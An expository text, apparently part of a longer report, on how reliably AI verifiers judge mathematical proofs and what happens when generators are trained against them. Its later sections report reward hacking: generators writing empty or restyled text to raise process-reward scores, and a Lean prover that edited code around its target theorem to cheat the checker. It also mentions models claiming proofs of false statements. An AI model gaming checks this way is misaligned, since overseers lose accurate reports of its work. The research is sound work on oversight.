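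Verifiers and human experts sometimes disagree about what a proof may leave unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an agent that checks each step against stated definitions, using 21 research-level proofs. The agent caught the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs, which ordinary model judges had missed, and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. One of the other three valid proofs took the reciprocals of a matrix's diagonal entries. The stated condition on the matrix allows some of those entries to be zero, but the human expert had assumed they were positive. Line 5 of the proof that 1 = 2 has the same kind of unchecked precondition. The agent was right by the written definition, though the expert's assumption was acceptable by the customs of the field.

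### Asking for proofs of false statements

A claimed proof of a false statement must be wrong, so nobody has to grade it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) apply this in BrokenArXiv, a test they rebuild every month from new mathematics papers. They look for papers that refute an earlier conjecture or prediction, and ask a model to prove the refuted claim. One such claim in the August edition was that in some group with an odd number of elements, exactly 1 in 17 pairs of elements commute.

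A response scores 3 points if it points out that the claim is false, 2 if it admits to an incomplete proof or openly changes the claim, 1 if it silently changes the claim and proves the new version, and 0 if it claims to have proved the original. A model that always declined to answer would get 2 points each time, or 66.7%. On the October edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 77.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%.

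GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August edition and never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not prove it in the other 91, scoring 82%. If the responses are independent, its rate of claiming false proofs on such questions is below about 1.8% at 95% confidence. Models regularly claimed to have proved false statements when the test first appeared in March 2026, so this is a large improvement in a few months.

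BrokenArXiv measures whether a generator is honest about its own attempts. A model could do well on it and still miss a flaw in someone else's proof. The results still matter for verification because a generator that reports its failures sends fewer flawed proofs to the verifier.

### Research-level proofs

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) had models prove lemmas from new mathematics papers, which often lack the short, well-known solutions of olympiad problems. In September 2025, three models each judged their own proofs, and mathematicians read 44 of the proofs that the models had accepted. The mathematicians upheld 83% of the proofs accepted by GPT-5, 80% of those accepted by DeepSeek-R1 and 67% of those accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 10 to 20 proofs per model, each percentage could easily be off by 20 points. The reviewers did not report on the rejected proofs, so the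 false rejection rate is unknown.

Those models are now old, and no mathematicians have graded the later batches, but the verdicts in those batches still differed between judges. In the April 2026 batch, GPT-5.5 wrote proofs of 120 lemmas and accepted 49 of its own proofs, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 therefore disagreed about at least 30 proofs, so between them they gave at least 30 wrong verdicts, whichever proofs are valid.

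A small check of a newer system is more encouraging. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 verdicts are favorable. One of its authors read 10 accepted proofs and found all of them correct. With only 10 proofs checked, the share of accepted proofs that are correct could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

### Repeated verdicts

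Majority voting is the most familiar way to combine several unreliable verdicts, but it suits verification poorly because it amplifies whatever the verifier usually does. If a verifier misses a certain subtle flaw 70% of the time and judges the proof nine times independently, a majority will miss the flaw 90% of the time. If one rejection is enough to fail the proof, the flaw gets through only when all nine verdicts miss it, which happens 4% of the time.

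Huang and colleagues tested *pessimistic verification*, which rejects a proof if any check reports a flaw. It kept improving as they added checks, while majority voting changed almost nothing. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. On 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but the share of valid proofs the model passed fell from 92% to 85%.

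This drawback grows with every further check, but the benefit can level off early. Suppose 5% of flawed proofs contain a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects, and the verifier passes each of the others 30% of the time on every check. The share of flawed proofs that pass all n checks is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ. The table compares this with a verifier that has the same error rate on a single check but makes every error independently.

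| Checks a proof must pass | Flawed proofs accepted, some flaws never detected | Flawed proofs accepted, all errors independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 5.0% | practically none |

A developer who measured only how often a single check passes a flawed proof, and assumed the checks were independent, would expect eight checks to let through about one flawed proof in 6,300. They would actually let through one in 20, and adding more checks would not reduce that rate.

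Varying the prompt makes errors less alike. Naik and colleagues compared 12 verdicts from a single prompt with 12 from a mixture of eight prompts, and accepted a proof when enough verdicts were favorable. The mixture was more accurate and more consistent. They attribute the difference to the high correlation among the single prompt's verdicts.

Using different models should help more, though the evidence is sobering. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs, of which human graders had passed 341. The models also saw a correct solution, which made their task easier than an overseer's. These counts follow from the rates he reports:

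| Who must accept | Valid proofs accepted (of 341) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 659) | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 277 | 63 | 81.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 303 | 120 | 71.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 325 | 183 | 64.0% |
| At least two of the three | 311 | 107 | 74.4% |
| All three | 265 | 45 | 85.5% |

Requiring all three models to accept a proof gave the most trustworthy acceptances, but human graders had still failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. If the models had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted only about 3 of the 659 flawed proofs, but they accepted 45. DeepSeek's model alone accepted 63 flawed proofs, and the other two models caught only 18 of those. The human graders may have marked some of the 45 too harshly, but it still seems likely that the models often miss the same subtle flaws.

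Studies of other tasks find the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine models whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole test. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models gave 252 verdicts on cases that another judge had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of those verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent of that judge's. Neither study involved proofs, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

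A test can also miss errors that a verifier shares with the model used to check it. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) report that a cheap automatic filter was 93.5% accurate on 200 solutions. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4 and resolved disagreements by hand. If both passed a flawed solution, nobody checked it by hand, and the filter's verdict counted as correct.

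### What an accepted proof is worth

Users mostly want to know how likely an accepted proof is to be valid, and the earlier example with 5% error rates showed that this depends heavily on how many of the submitted proofs are valid. If v is the share of valid proofs, a the share of valid proofs that pass and f the share of flawed proofs that pass, then

share of accepted proofs that are valid = va ÷ (va + (1 − v)f).

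If a verifier passes 90% of valid proofs and 10% of flawed ones, and only 10 of 1,000 proofs are valid, it accepts 9 valid proofs and 99 flawed ones, so only about 8% of the proofs it accepts are valid. The next table adds Grayzel's unanimous panel, which passed 77.7% of valid proofs and about 6.8% of flawed ones.

| Valid proofs among those submitted | Valid among accepted, 90%/10% verifier | Valid among accepted, unanimous panel |
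|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 92% |
| 10% | 50% | 56% |
| 1% | 8% | 10% |

The panel's reported precision of 85.5% therefore holds only when about a third of the proofs are valid, as in that test. A system that tries thousands of approaches to an open problem could easily produce a hundred or more flawed proofs for every valid one. If 1% of its proofs are valid and a user wants 99% of the accepted proofs to be valid, a verifier that accepts 90% of valid proofs can accept at most about one in 11,000 flawed ones. Demonstrating such a low rate would require testing the verifier on more than 30,000 flawed proofs without a single false acceptance. The largest collection of graded olympiad proofs described here contains 1,000.

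Balanced accuracy gives false acceptances and false rejections equal weight, which hides how much more false acceptances matter when nearly all submitted proofs are flawed. In that case, halving the false acceptance rate nearly doubles the odds that an accepted proof is valid, while raising the share of valid proofs accepted from 90% to 100% barely changes them. In a search over many attempts, it is therefore usually worth tolerating more false rejections to get fewer false acceptances.

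Long chains, by contrast, require a very low false rejection rate when the verifier judges one step at a time. At a rate of 1% per step, the verifier rejects about 40% of sound 50-step chains. To pass 95% of them, it can wrongly reject only about one valid step in 1,000. For 1,000-step chains, the limit is about one in 20,000.

Peyronnet and colleagues saw this effect when GPT-5 judged its own proofs of 358 lemmas. It accepted 106 when it judged each proof as a whole, but 55 when it judged every step and failed any proof with a rejected step. They think the stepwise verdicts were too strict, because the model tended to object to imprecisions that a human reader would ignore. A more lenient threshold for each step would pass more sound chains, but it would also pass more chains with one fatal error, because the verifier would only have to wrongly accept that one step.

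### Cases outside the tests

None of these benchmarks measures how a verifier performs against a generator trained to satisfy it. The errors in them either come from generators that had no access to the verifier or were deliberately inserted by people or models. A generator trained to pass the verifier may exploit even a rare blind spot in most of the proofs it submits.

Most of the evidence on supplied proofs also leaves out the strongest recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 appear above only as generators, in tests of whether they admit failure. They are probably better verifiers than GPT-5.5, but how much better is unknown. Evidence from law, medicine or long-running agents would be even more useful than tests of these models, because the human-graded tests above cover only mathematics, textbook science and logic puzzles, mostly in chains short enough to read in one sitting.

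A test score gives a disastrous false acceptance the same weight as a trivial one. When expert readers provide the labels, the test can only include reasoning that those readers can judge.

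## What examples can guarantee about a verifier

A verifier's test score describes only the chains in the test. Learning theory, the mathematics of generalizing from examples, covers what that score implies for other chains. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to verifiers. The paper's guarantees don't require anyone to state a verifier's criterion, so they are the most precise support available for relying on a track record. They also make clear what assumptions that reliance requires.

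### How many examples are enough

Suppose a developer has a finite set H of candidate verifiers. One of them judges every step correctly, but nobody knows which. A fixed source, such as a particular generator working on particular problems, produces reasoning chains at random. An expert marks the first faulty step in each chain, or marks the whole chain correct. The developer runs each candidate on the chains step by step and keeps any candidate that agrees with the expert on every chain.

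Let |H| be the number of candidates. If the number of labeled chains is at least

(1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier is wrong about at most a share ε of new chains from the same source. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are about 13.8 and 4.6, so the developer needs about 1,842 chains.

In the proof, a candidate is bad if it is wrong about more than 1% of chains. A bad candidate agrees with the expert on a random chain less than 99% of the time, so it agrees on all 1,842 chains with probability below 0.99¹⁸⁴², or about 9 in a billion. There are fewer than a million bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees on all 1,842 is below 1%.

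The number of candidates has little effect on how many chains are needed. A trillion candidates would require only 3,224 chains, whereas reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% would require ten times as many. For infinite collections, a similar bound replaces ln |H| with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the collection can label in every possible combination.

### Feedback changes the chains

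This guarantee covers only chains from the original source, and using the verifier can change the source. Suppose training chains with a zero divisor nearly always contain the words "divide both sides". A candidate verifier that looks for zero divisors only near the word "divide" could agree with the expert on all 1,842 chains. It would also reject line 5 of the proof that 1 = 2. But a generator that receives this rejection as feedback might rewrite line 5 as "both sides have the factor a − b, so the other factors are equal". The verifier would accept the new line, which makes the same mistake. The verifier's error rate on the original source can still be below 1%, because the generator rarely wrote the step this way before it received feedback.

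Balcan and colleagues point out two problems with this kind of use. The generator gets several tries and stops when the verifier accepts one, so the final chain is not a random draw, even if every try comes from the original source. The revised chains may also come from a different source, which depends on the verifier's verdicts. A developer can label some revised chains and retrain the verifier on them, but the new verifier will give different feedback, which will change the chains again. This shift can happen even if the generator revises chains only to correct mistakes, and training it to produce chains the verifier accepts can make the shift larger.

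### Rejecting every flawed chain

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, *trustable* verification. The problems still come from a fixed source, but the chains can come from any source. The verifier must reject every flawed chain on all but a share ε of the problems. This leaves some problems unprotected, unlike the interactive proofs described earlier, whose guarantee holds for every problem.

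To reach this goal, the learner needs correct proofs for the training problems, and the number of possible steps must be finite. If each problem has only a few correct proofs and the learner sees all of them, it can construct flawed examples by taking a correct proof up to some point and adding any step that no correct proof takes there. With 1,000 possible steps and a single correct proof of 20 steps, each problem provides 20 × 999 = 19,980 flawed examples. Every flawed chain departs from the correct proofs at some step, and the learner's examples include that departure. A candidate that judges all of a problem's examples correctly will reject every flawed chain for that problem. The earlier formula applies again, but the 1,842 examples are now problems instead of chains.

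These conditions are demanding. If a step can be any string of 30 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹²⁰ possible steps, far too many to list. The verifier will also reject valid proofs that the source did not supply. And if each problem has one listed proof and the possible steps are few enough to search, learning to verify is as hard as learning to solve the problems, because a solver can use the verifier to write the proof. It tries every first step until the verifier accepts one, then every second step, and so on.

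Most problems have many correct proofs, and the learner may see only one of them, chosen at random. It then can't assume that a different step is a fault, so it has no flawed examples. It can still avoid every false acceptance by keeping all the candidates that accept the example proofs, and accepting a new chain only if all of them do. The correct verifier is always among them, so a flawed chain always gets at least one rejection. But any remaining candidate can also veto a valid proof. For the verifier to accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct proofs on all but a share ε of problems, the bound requires

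(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

examples. With a million candidates, η = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 693 million. The cost now grows in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm.

In the worst case, no method can avoid this growth. Suppose there are a million kinds of chain, exactly one kind is flawed, and each candidate rejects a different kind. A correct example shows that its own kind is sound but gives no information about which of the others is flawed. After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 kinds could still be the flawed one. A verifier that accepts half of the correct chains has to accept about 250,000 of these kinds, so it accepts the flawed one with probability at least about one third.

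Some collections can be learned from far fewer examples. Suppose each candidate is a list of permitted inference rules chosen from the same 20, which gives 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million. If the learner permits exactly the rules it has seen in correct proofs, it never permits a bad rule, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules instead of the number of candidates. This works because the rules that two lists have in common form another list in the collection. Neural networks of a fixed size generally can't be combined like this. This is a fair argument for explicit rules, since a verifier made of them can get the strong guarantee from few examples.

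### A budget for false acceptances

A learner that is allowed a few false acceptances can often make far fewer false rejections. Balcan and colleagues study this trade-off in a 2026 paper, listed by the machine learning conference ICML as *Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers*. They don't assume that the reasoning chains come from a fixed source. In *online learning*, chains arrive one at a time and may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. The verifier judges each chain, an expert reveals the first faulty step, and the verifier updates. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes, regardless of how long the sequence is or who chooses the chains.

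If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can accept a step whenever a majority of the remaining candidates do. After each mistake, it drops the candidates that were wrong, which is at least half of those remaining, so with a million candidates it makes at most 19 mistakes.

In the example with one flawed kind of chain among a million, a verifier that must never accept a flawed step has to reject each kind until the expert clears it, so it may make 999,999 mistakes. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept everything until the expert identifies the flawed kind, and it will make no mistakes after that.

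Other collections fall between these extremes. A bound from the 2026 paper gives these limits for any collection of a million candidates that includes a correct one:

| False acceptances allowed | Limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 4 | 42 |
| No limit | 19 |

Allowing the first false acceptance makes by far the largest difference. Whether to allow it depends on how much harm it does compared with false rejections. In the example with one flawed kind, allowing it is worthwhile unless a false acceptance does more harm than 999,999 false rejections. For some infinite collections, though, the number of mistakes has no limit until the number of false acceptances allowed reaches a critical size.

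A practical system can also set its limit on false rejections. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes one that proposes possible errors in a solution, then uses repeated votes to decide which are real. With that limit fixed, splitting solutions into finer parts at first helped the system catch a larger share of flawed solutions, but the gains leveled off.

### What recordings leave out

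Online learning needs an expert throughout training. It would be easier to record a generator working with a perfect verifier, such as a careful expert, and train the learned verifier to imitate the recorded verdicts. Balcan and colleagues prove that this approach, called *behavior cloning*, can require many more examples. A perfect verifier never rejects a valid step, so the recordings don't show how the generator reacts to such a rejection.

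Suppose the learned verifier rejects a valid step. The generator then abandons a good argument and tries a bad one that it would not otherwise have written. The recordings contain nothing like the bad argument, so the verifier may accept it. A false rejection can therefore lead to a false acceptance, so it can do harm even when the generator can try again.

In the paper's worst case, a verifier trained on m recordings (behavior cloning) either rejects valid steps at a rate that more recordings do not reduce, or has a false acceptance rate of order d/m, where d is the VC dimension. Training on the chains that arise from the learned verifier's own verdicts lowers the false acceptance rate to order 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 1,000, behavior cloning could need on the order of a thousand times as many examples to reach the same false acceptance rate. The proof uses an extreme generator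 that, after one wrong rejection, proposes a particular flawed step at least half the time, and real generators may react less strongly. Recordings can also be enough if they include every correct proof of each training problem, because the learner can then look up the right verdict on any chain that comes up.

### Making a weak generator reliable

A good step-by-step verifier can also greatly improve a weak generator. The generator in the earlier example, whose proposed steps were valid 20% of the time, would complete a 20-step chain unaided with probability 0.2²⁰, or about one in 95 trillion. Now add an ideal verifier, which makes no mistakes, and allow 30 tries at each step. All 30 tries fail with probability 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12%, so the chance of completing the chain is

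(1 − 0.8³⁰)²⁰ ≈ 97.5%.

This takes about five tries per step on average, or 100 in total. Even a 1,000-step chain would need a limit of only 48 tries per step for the same reliability.

Balcan and colleagues prove a similar result for learned verifiers. Their system either produces a complete chain or answers "I don't know". The bounds on its error rates are proportional to the limits on the verifier's mistakes during training. For example, if those limits are one false acceptance and 99 false rejections, and the target for the two error rates combined is 1%, then with high probability over the training, the system outputs a flawed chain on at most 0.01% of problems. The guarantee also covers chains that the generator revised after feedback, because the training included that feedback.

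Without such a guarantee, amplification can fail badly. With this generator, a verifier that passed 5% of flawed steps left most ten-step chains invalid. For 95% of finished 20-step chains to be valid, the verifier can pass at most about one in 1,560 flawed steps. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that the weaker the generator, the larger the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Amplification is therefore least dependable for weak generators, which need it most.

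Sampling more attempts does not solve this problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reviews evidence from programming, where unit tests act as the verifier. The tests sometimes accept incorrect programs, which limits how accurate repeated sampling can become, and the best number of attempts is often small.

Small errors in a verifier's scores can also add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that score how promising a partial chain is. In one example, a generator writes a string from the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and must avoid *c*. The scores are correct except that they are slightly too high after each *a*, so the generator chooses *a* slightly too often at every position. The total distortion grows with the square root of the string's length until the method fails entirely. Rohatgi and colleagues let the generator backtrack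 at random, with probabilities based on the scores, and prove that this stops the distortion from growing with length for a broad class of errors. But if the verifier scores a flawed chain as highly as a valid one at every step, backtracking makes the generator no more likely to abandon the flawed chain than the valid one.

### Real networks and the ideal verifier

Developers usually create a verifier by adjusting a network's weights, not by picking one from a list of a million. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first formula then requires about 1.1 trillion labeled chains, while PRM800K has labels for 75,000 solutions. Networks usually generalize far better than such bounds suggest, but developers know this from experience, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

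A developer could instead count only finished verifiers as candidates. For 1,000 of them, the formula requires about 1,151 chains, but it assumes that one of them is perfect. None of the models in the proof-grading tests was. Without a perfect candidate, the developer can only try to get close to the best one. By a bound in Balcan and colleagues, choosing from a million candidates a verifier with an error rate within one percentage point of the best takes about 382,000 chains. If the best candidate misjudges 10% of chains, the chosen one may misjudge 11%. How to extend the results on false acceptance budgets to this case is still an open question.

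*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on a task if evaluators disagree about which outputs are acceptable. If 70% of qualified lawyers consider the penalty in the tenant's lease disproportionate and 30% do not, any fixed verdict contradicts at least 30% of them.

The theory also assumes that an expert can check each step using only the problem and the steps before it. An expert can check line 5 of the proof that 1 = 2 this way, but not a step that relies on "Lemma 4, proved below", although authors can usually reorder such proofs. Amplification also requires that the generator be able to continue from every step the expert approves. The expert therefore has to judge whether a valid step makes progress, which is often closer to predicting than to checking. The expansion of (1 + x)(1 + 2x)…(1 + 20x) in the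 earlier example was valid but unlikely to lead to the answer.

Wrong labels do even more damage, because the basic method drops a candidate after one disagreement with the expert. If each of the 1,842 labels has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that the correct verifier is kept is 0.99¹⁸⁴², or about 9 in a billion, roughly the same as for a bad candidate. Methods that tolerate some disagreement avoid this, but they need more data and still learn any mistake that the experts make consistently.

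Programs that supply labels make mistakes too. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard checker for GSM8K that searches for "The answer is" followed by a number and marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently. Formal tools are more dependable but cover fewer tasks. *VeriBound* (2026) aims to bound the errors of verifiers that learn from steps labeled by formal tools and then judge tasks those tools may not be able to check. Any such bound needs an assumption about how the formally labeled tasks relate to the new ones, and labels from the former alone can't test that assumption.

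Human experts could label a wider range of steps, but interactive training would take a lot of their time. In the 20-step example, the generator proposes about 100 steps per problem, and the expert has to judge all of them. For 10,000 problems, that is a million judgments, more than PRM800K contains. A stronger model could make these judgments instead, but the guarantee would then depend on that model being right.

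## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a verifier

If developers use a verifier's verdicts as the reward in training, the generator becomes more likely to write whatever the verifier accepts, including the flawed chains it accepts by mistake. The verifier's accuracy measured before training can greatly overstate its accuracy afterwards. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model's reward rises without a matching improvement at the task.

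### How training multiplies rare mistakes

Suppose a generator works on hard problems, and at first 20% of its chains are valid. Another 79% contain flaws that the verifier always catches, and the remaining 1% contain a kind of flaw that it never catches. The verifier also mistakenly rejects a tenth of the valid chains. Its verdicts are therefore right 97% of the time.

In each round of training, the generator learns to imitate the chains that the verifier has just accepted. It then writes each kind of chain in proportion to how many of that kind passed:

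| Rounds of training | Chains the verifier accepts | Chains that are valid | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 20% | 97% |
| 1 | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| 10 | 91% | 87% | 79% |
| 30 | 95% | 46% | 41% |
| 50 | 99% | 9% | 8% |

The first round improves the generator by removing the flaws that the verifier can catch. After that, chains with undetected flaws always pass while valid chains pass 90% of the time, so the ratio of flawed chains to valid ones grows by 11% per round. The verifier stays the same, but its 97% accuracy was an average over a mix of chains that the generator no longer writes, and guarantees that assume a fixed source of chains do not apply. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so developers who watched only that rate would think the generator was steadily improving.

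The decline depends on the verifier favoring chains with undetected flaws over valid ones. If it accepted every valid chain, the flawed share would stay at about 5%. But on problems the generator can't solve, every accepted chain is flawed from the start, and more training only reinforces the mistakes.

### Early measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized against a reward model, a network that scores its responses. They used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human raters and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

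They related the gold score to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, the gold score at first rises like the square root of this divergence and later declines. When the optimization consisted of picking the best of n responses, the curve had the form

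gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n selection to reach both the gains and the decline. Larger language models performed better overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as large.

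The gold standard was a learned model, so the experiment shows one learned model diverging from another, not from the truth. The experiment also used general responses rather than reasoning chains. For mathematics, researchers can replace the gold model with a check of the final answer, and most of the later studies do.

### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says it used no learned verifier to train a model on reasoning tasks. It had observed that learned reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. Instead, a program compared final answers with known ones or ran code against tests, and a second reward covered formatting. With these rewards alone, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME,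 a math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of the project, lists further reasons that DeepSeek gave for dropping process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also claimed that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

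DeepSeek used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, where it had no rule to apply. It added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Ten months later, it released DeepSeekMath-V2, whose training alternated between improving a proof generator against a learned verifier and improving the verifier.

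### Training against process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested DeepSeek's worry directly. They trained a small generator (1.5 billion parameters) on AIME problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With Skywork's reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen team's reward model, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

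The Qwen model's reward was the lowest score of any step, and the generator ended up writing text that contained no mathematical claims. Arguably the verifier made no mistake, since text without claims contains no wrong step. A chain that repeats "a = b, therefore b = a" would also pass. Even a perfect judge of steps could be a bad reward, because a check for validity does not require progress.

For the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from style. They had a language model reword the trained generator's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording reduced it to 0.472, so by this measure style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest can't have been mostly better mathematics either, because so few answers were right.

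This was a harsh test because the generator could solve almost none of the problems, so there were hardly any valid chains for the reward to favor. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used easier problems and more capable generators. It trained two process reward models on the solutions in PRM800K, one with the human step labels and one without. The unsupervised model learned to place the first error where a general language model, reading many solutions together, judged an error most plausible. The table gives the generators' average accuracy on three mathematics tests after training with each reward.

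| Generator | Program that checks answers | Supervised reward model | Unsupervised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%, before hacking began | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed within 50 iterations | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed too early to test | 48.6%, before hacking began |

Two of the three generators completed their training on the unsupervised model's scores alone, with no sign of hacking, and did better than when they were trained with a program that knew the right answers. It was therefore too strong to say that hacking is inevitable. But the supervised model failed with all three generators, although it had the same design and had learned from human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues investigated the difference but say they have not fully explained it, so developers can't yet tell beforehand which verifier will remain reliable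 during training. The tests also measured only how many answers were right.

### What differed when training worked

Some successful projects kept updating the verifier during training. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) began each round by treating the step where the verifier's score dropped most as the likely first error in a solution. It checked this by generating rollouts from that step and the one before it and comparing their results with the known answer. The corrected labels were then used to train the next verifier. Over three rounds, each of three small generators improved its accuracy on grade-school problems by 4 to 5 percentage points. A verifier that was also updated every round, but only with labels for whole solutions, became less accurate after an early peak.

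Chen and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers from different rounds and found more labeling errors than with pairs from the same round. An old verifier's past accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will judge a new generator. Retraining the verifier is not enough on its own, because Yang and colleagues warn that generators and evaluators that develop together may adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stalls. *SAPO* guarded against this with known answers, and DeepSeekMath-V2 did so with expert labels in its early rounds. The sneaky provers in legibility training served a related purpose by giving the verifier convincing mistakes.

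Another approach is to limit how far the generator moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on grade-school problems with a small language model as the judge. Without limits, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. Two penalties each prevented the worst of this. One was on KL divergence, and the other steered training away from points where small changes to the generator's weights have large effects. The second penalty gave better final accuracy, and training with it and a weak judge worked as well as training with a stronger judge without it.

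In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score that a model reached at a given divergence. This is compatible with the previous result, because the penalty can still stop a model from going far past the peak in gold score, as ending training early would. Using it this way requires knowing roughly where the peak is, which takes an independent measure of correctness.

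To make some of the rewards reliable, Gadetsky and colleagues added a check of the final answer for 10% of the training data. With the supervised reward model, this let one generator train long enough to be worth testing, but all three generators still began hacking the reward.

*QED-Nano* (2026) is more encouraging because it concerns whole proofs. The team trained a small model to write olympiad-level proofs, with a 20-billion-parameter language model grading them against a rubric for each problem. Scores in training and on two separate proof benchmarks rose together, even without a KL penalty. However, an overseer of new reasoning would not have such rubrics.

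### Rules under the same test

Programs that apply explicit rules also make mistakes, and training can exploit those too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and learned checkers of final answers. When the rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of right answers on average, usually because of an unexpected format, and the rate was higher for stronger generators. Huang and colleagues then let learned checkers reconsider the answers that the rules had rejected, and trained a generator with each combination:

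| Checker used in training | Best average accuracy on six mathematics tests | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | No |
| Rules, then a general language model | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then the same language model after training as a checker | 55.6% | Yes, after about 450 iterations |

Before it was used as a reward, the specially trained checker was more accurate than the general model. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 49% for the general model, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. Yet it worked worse as a reward. The rewards it gave eventually surged while independent ratings by GPT-4o fell, and the training collapsed.

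The general model was also vulnerable, accepting many meaningless answers in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find these answers during training. If so, a verifier that shows no hacking with one generator may still be hacked by a stronger one. A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was much more robust in these tests and showed no hacking when used in training.

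Rule-based checking failed more dramatically in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which reports on training a model to write Lean proofs. Around the 80th step of training, the pass rate suddenly shot up. The checking program ran Lean and confirmed that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit the code around the theorem, and the model had learned to cheat. The developers wrote a stricter check of the code's structure, went back to step 80 and resumed training. They then compared both versions on 1,024 problems:

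| | Cheating model | Model after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Passes Lean and the check of the theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The original check was an explicit rule, and a score based on it was as misleading as the worst learned rewards. Lean has had similar problems. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how one of Lean's proof commands failed to flag gaps under certain conditions, so invalid proofs compiled. It argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level.

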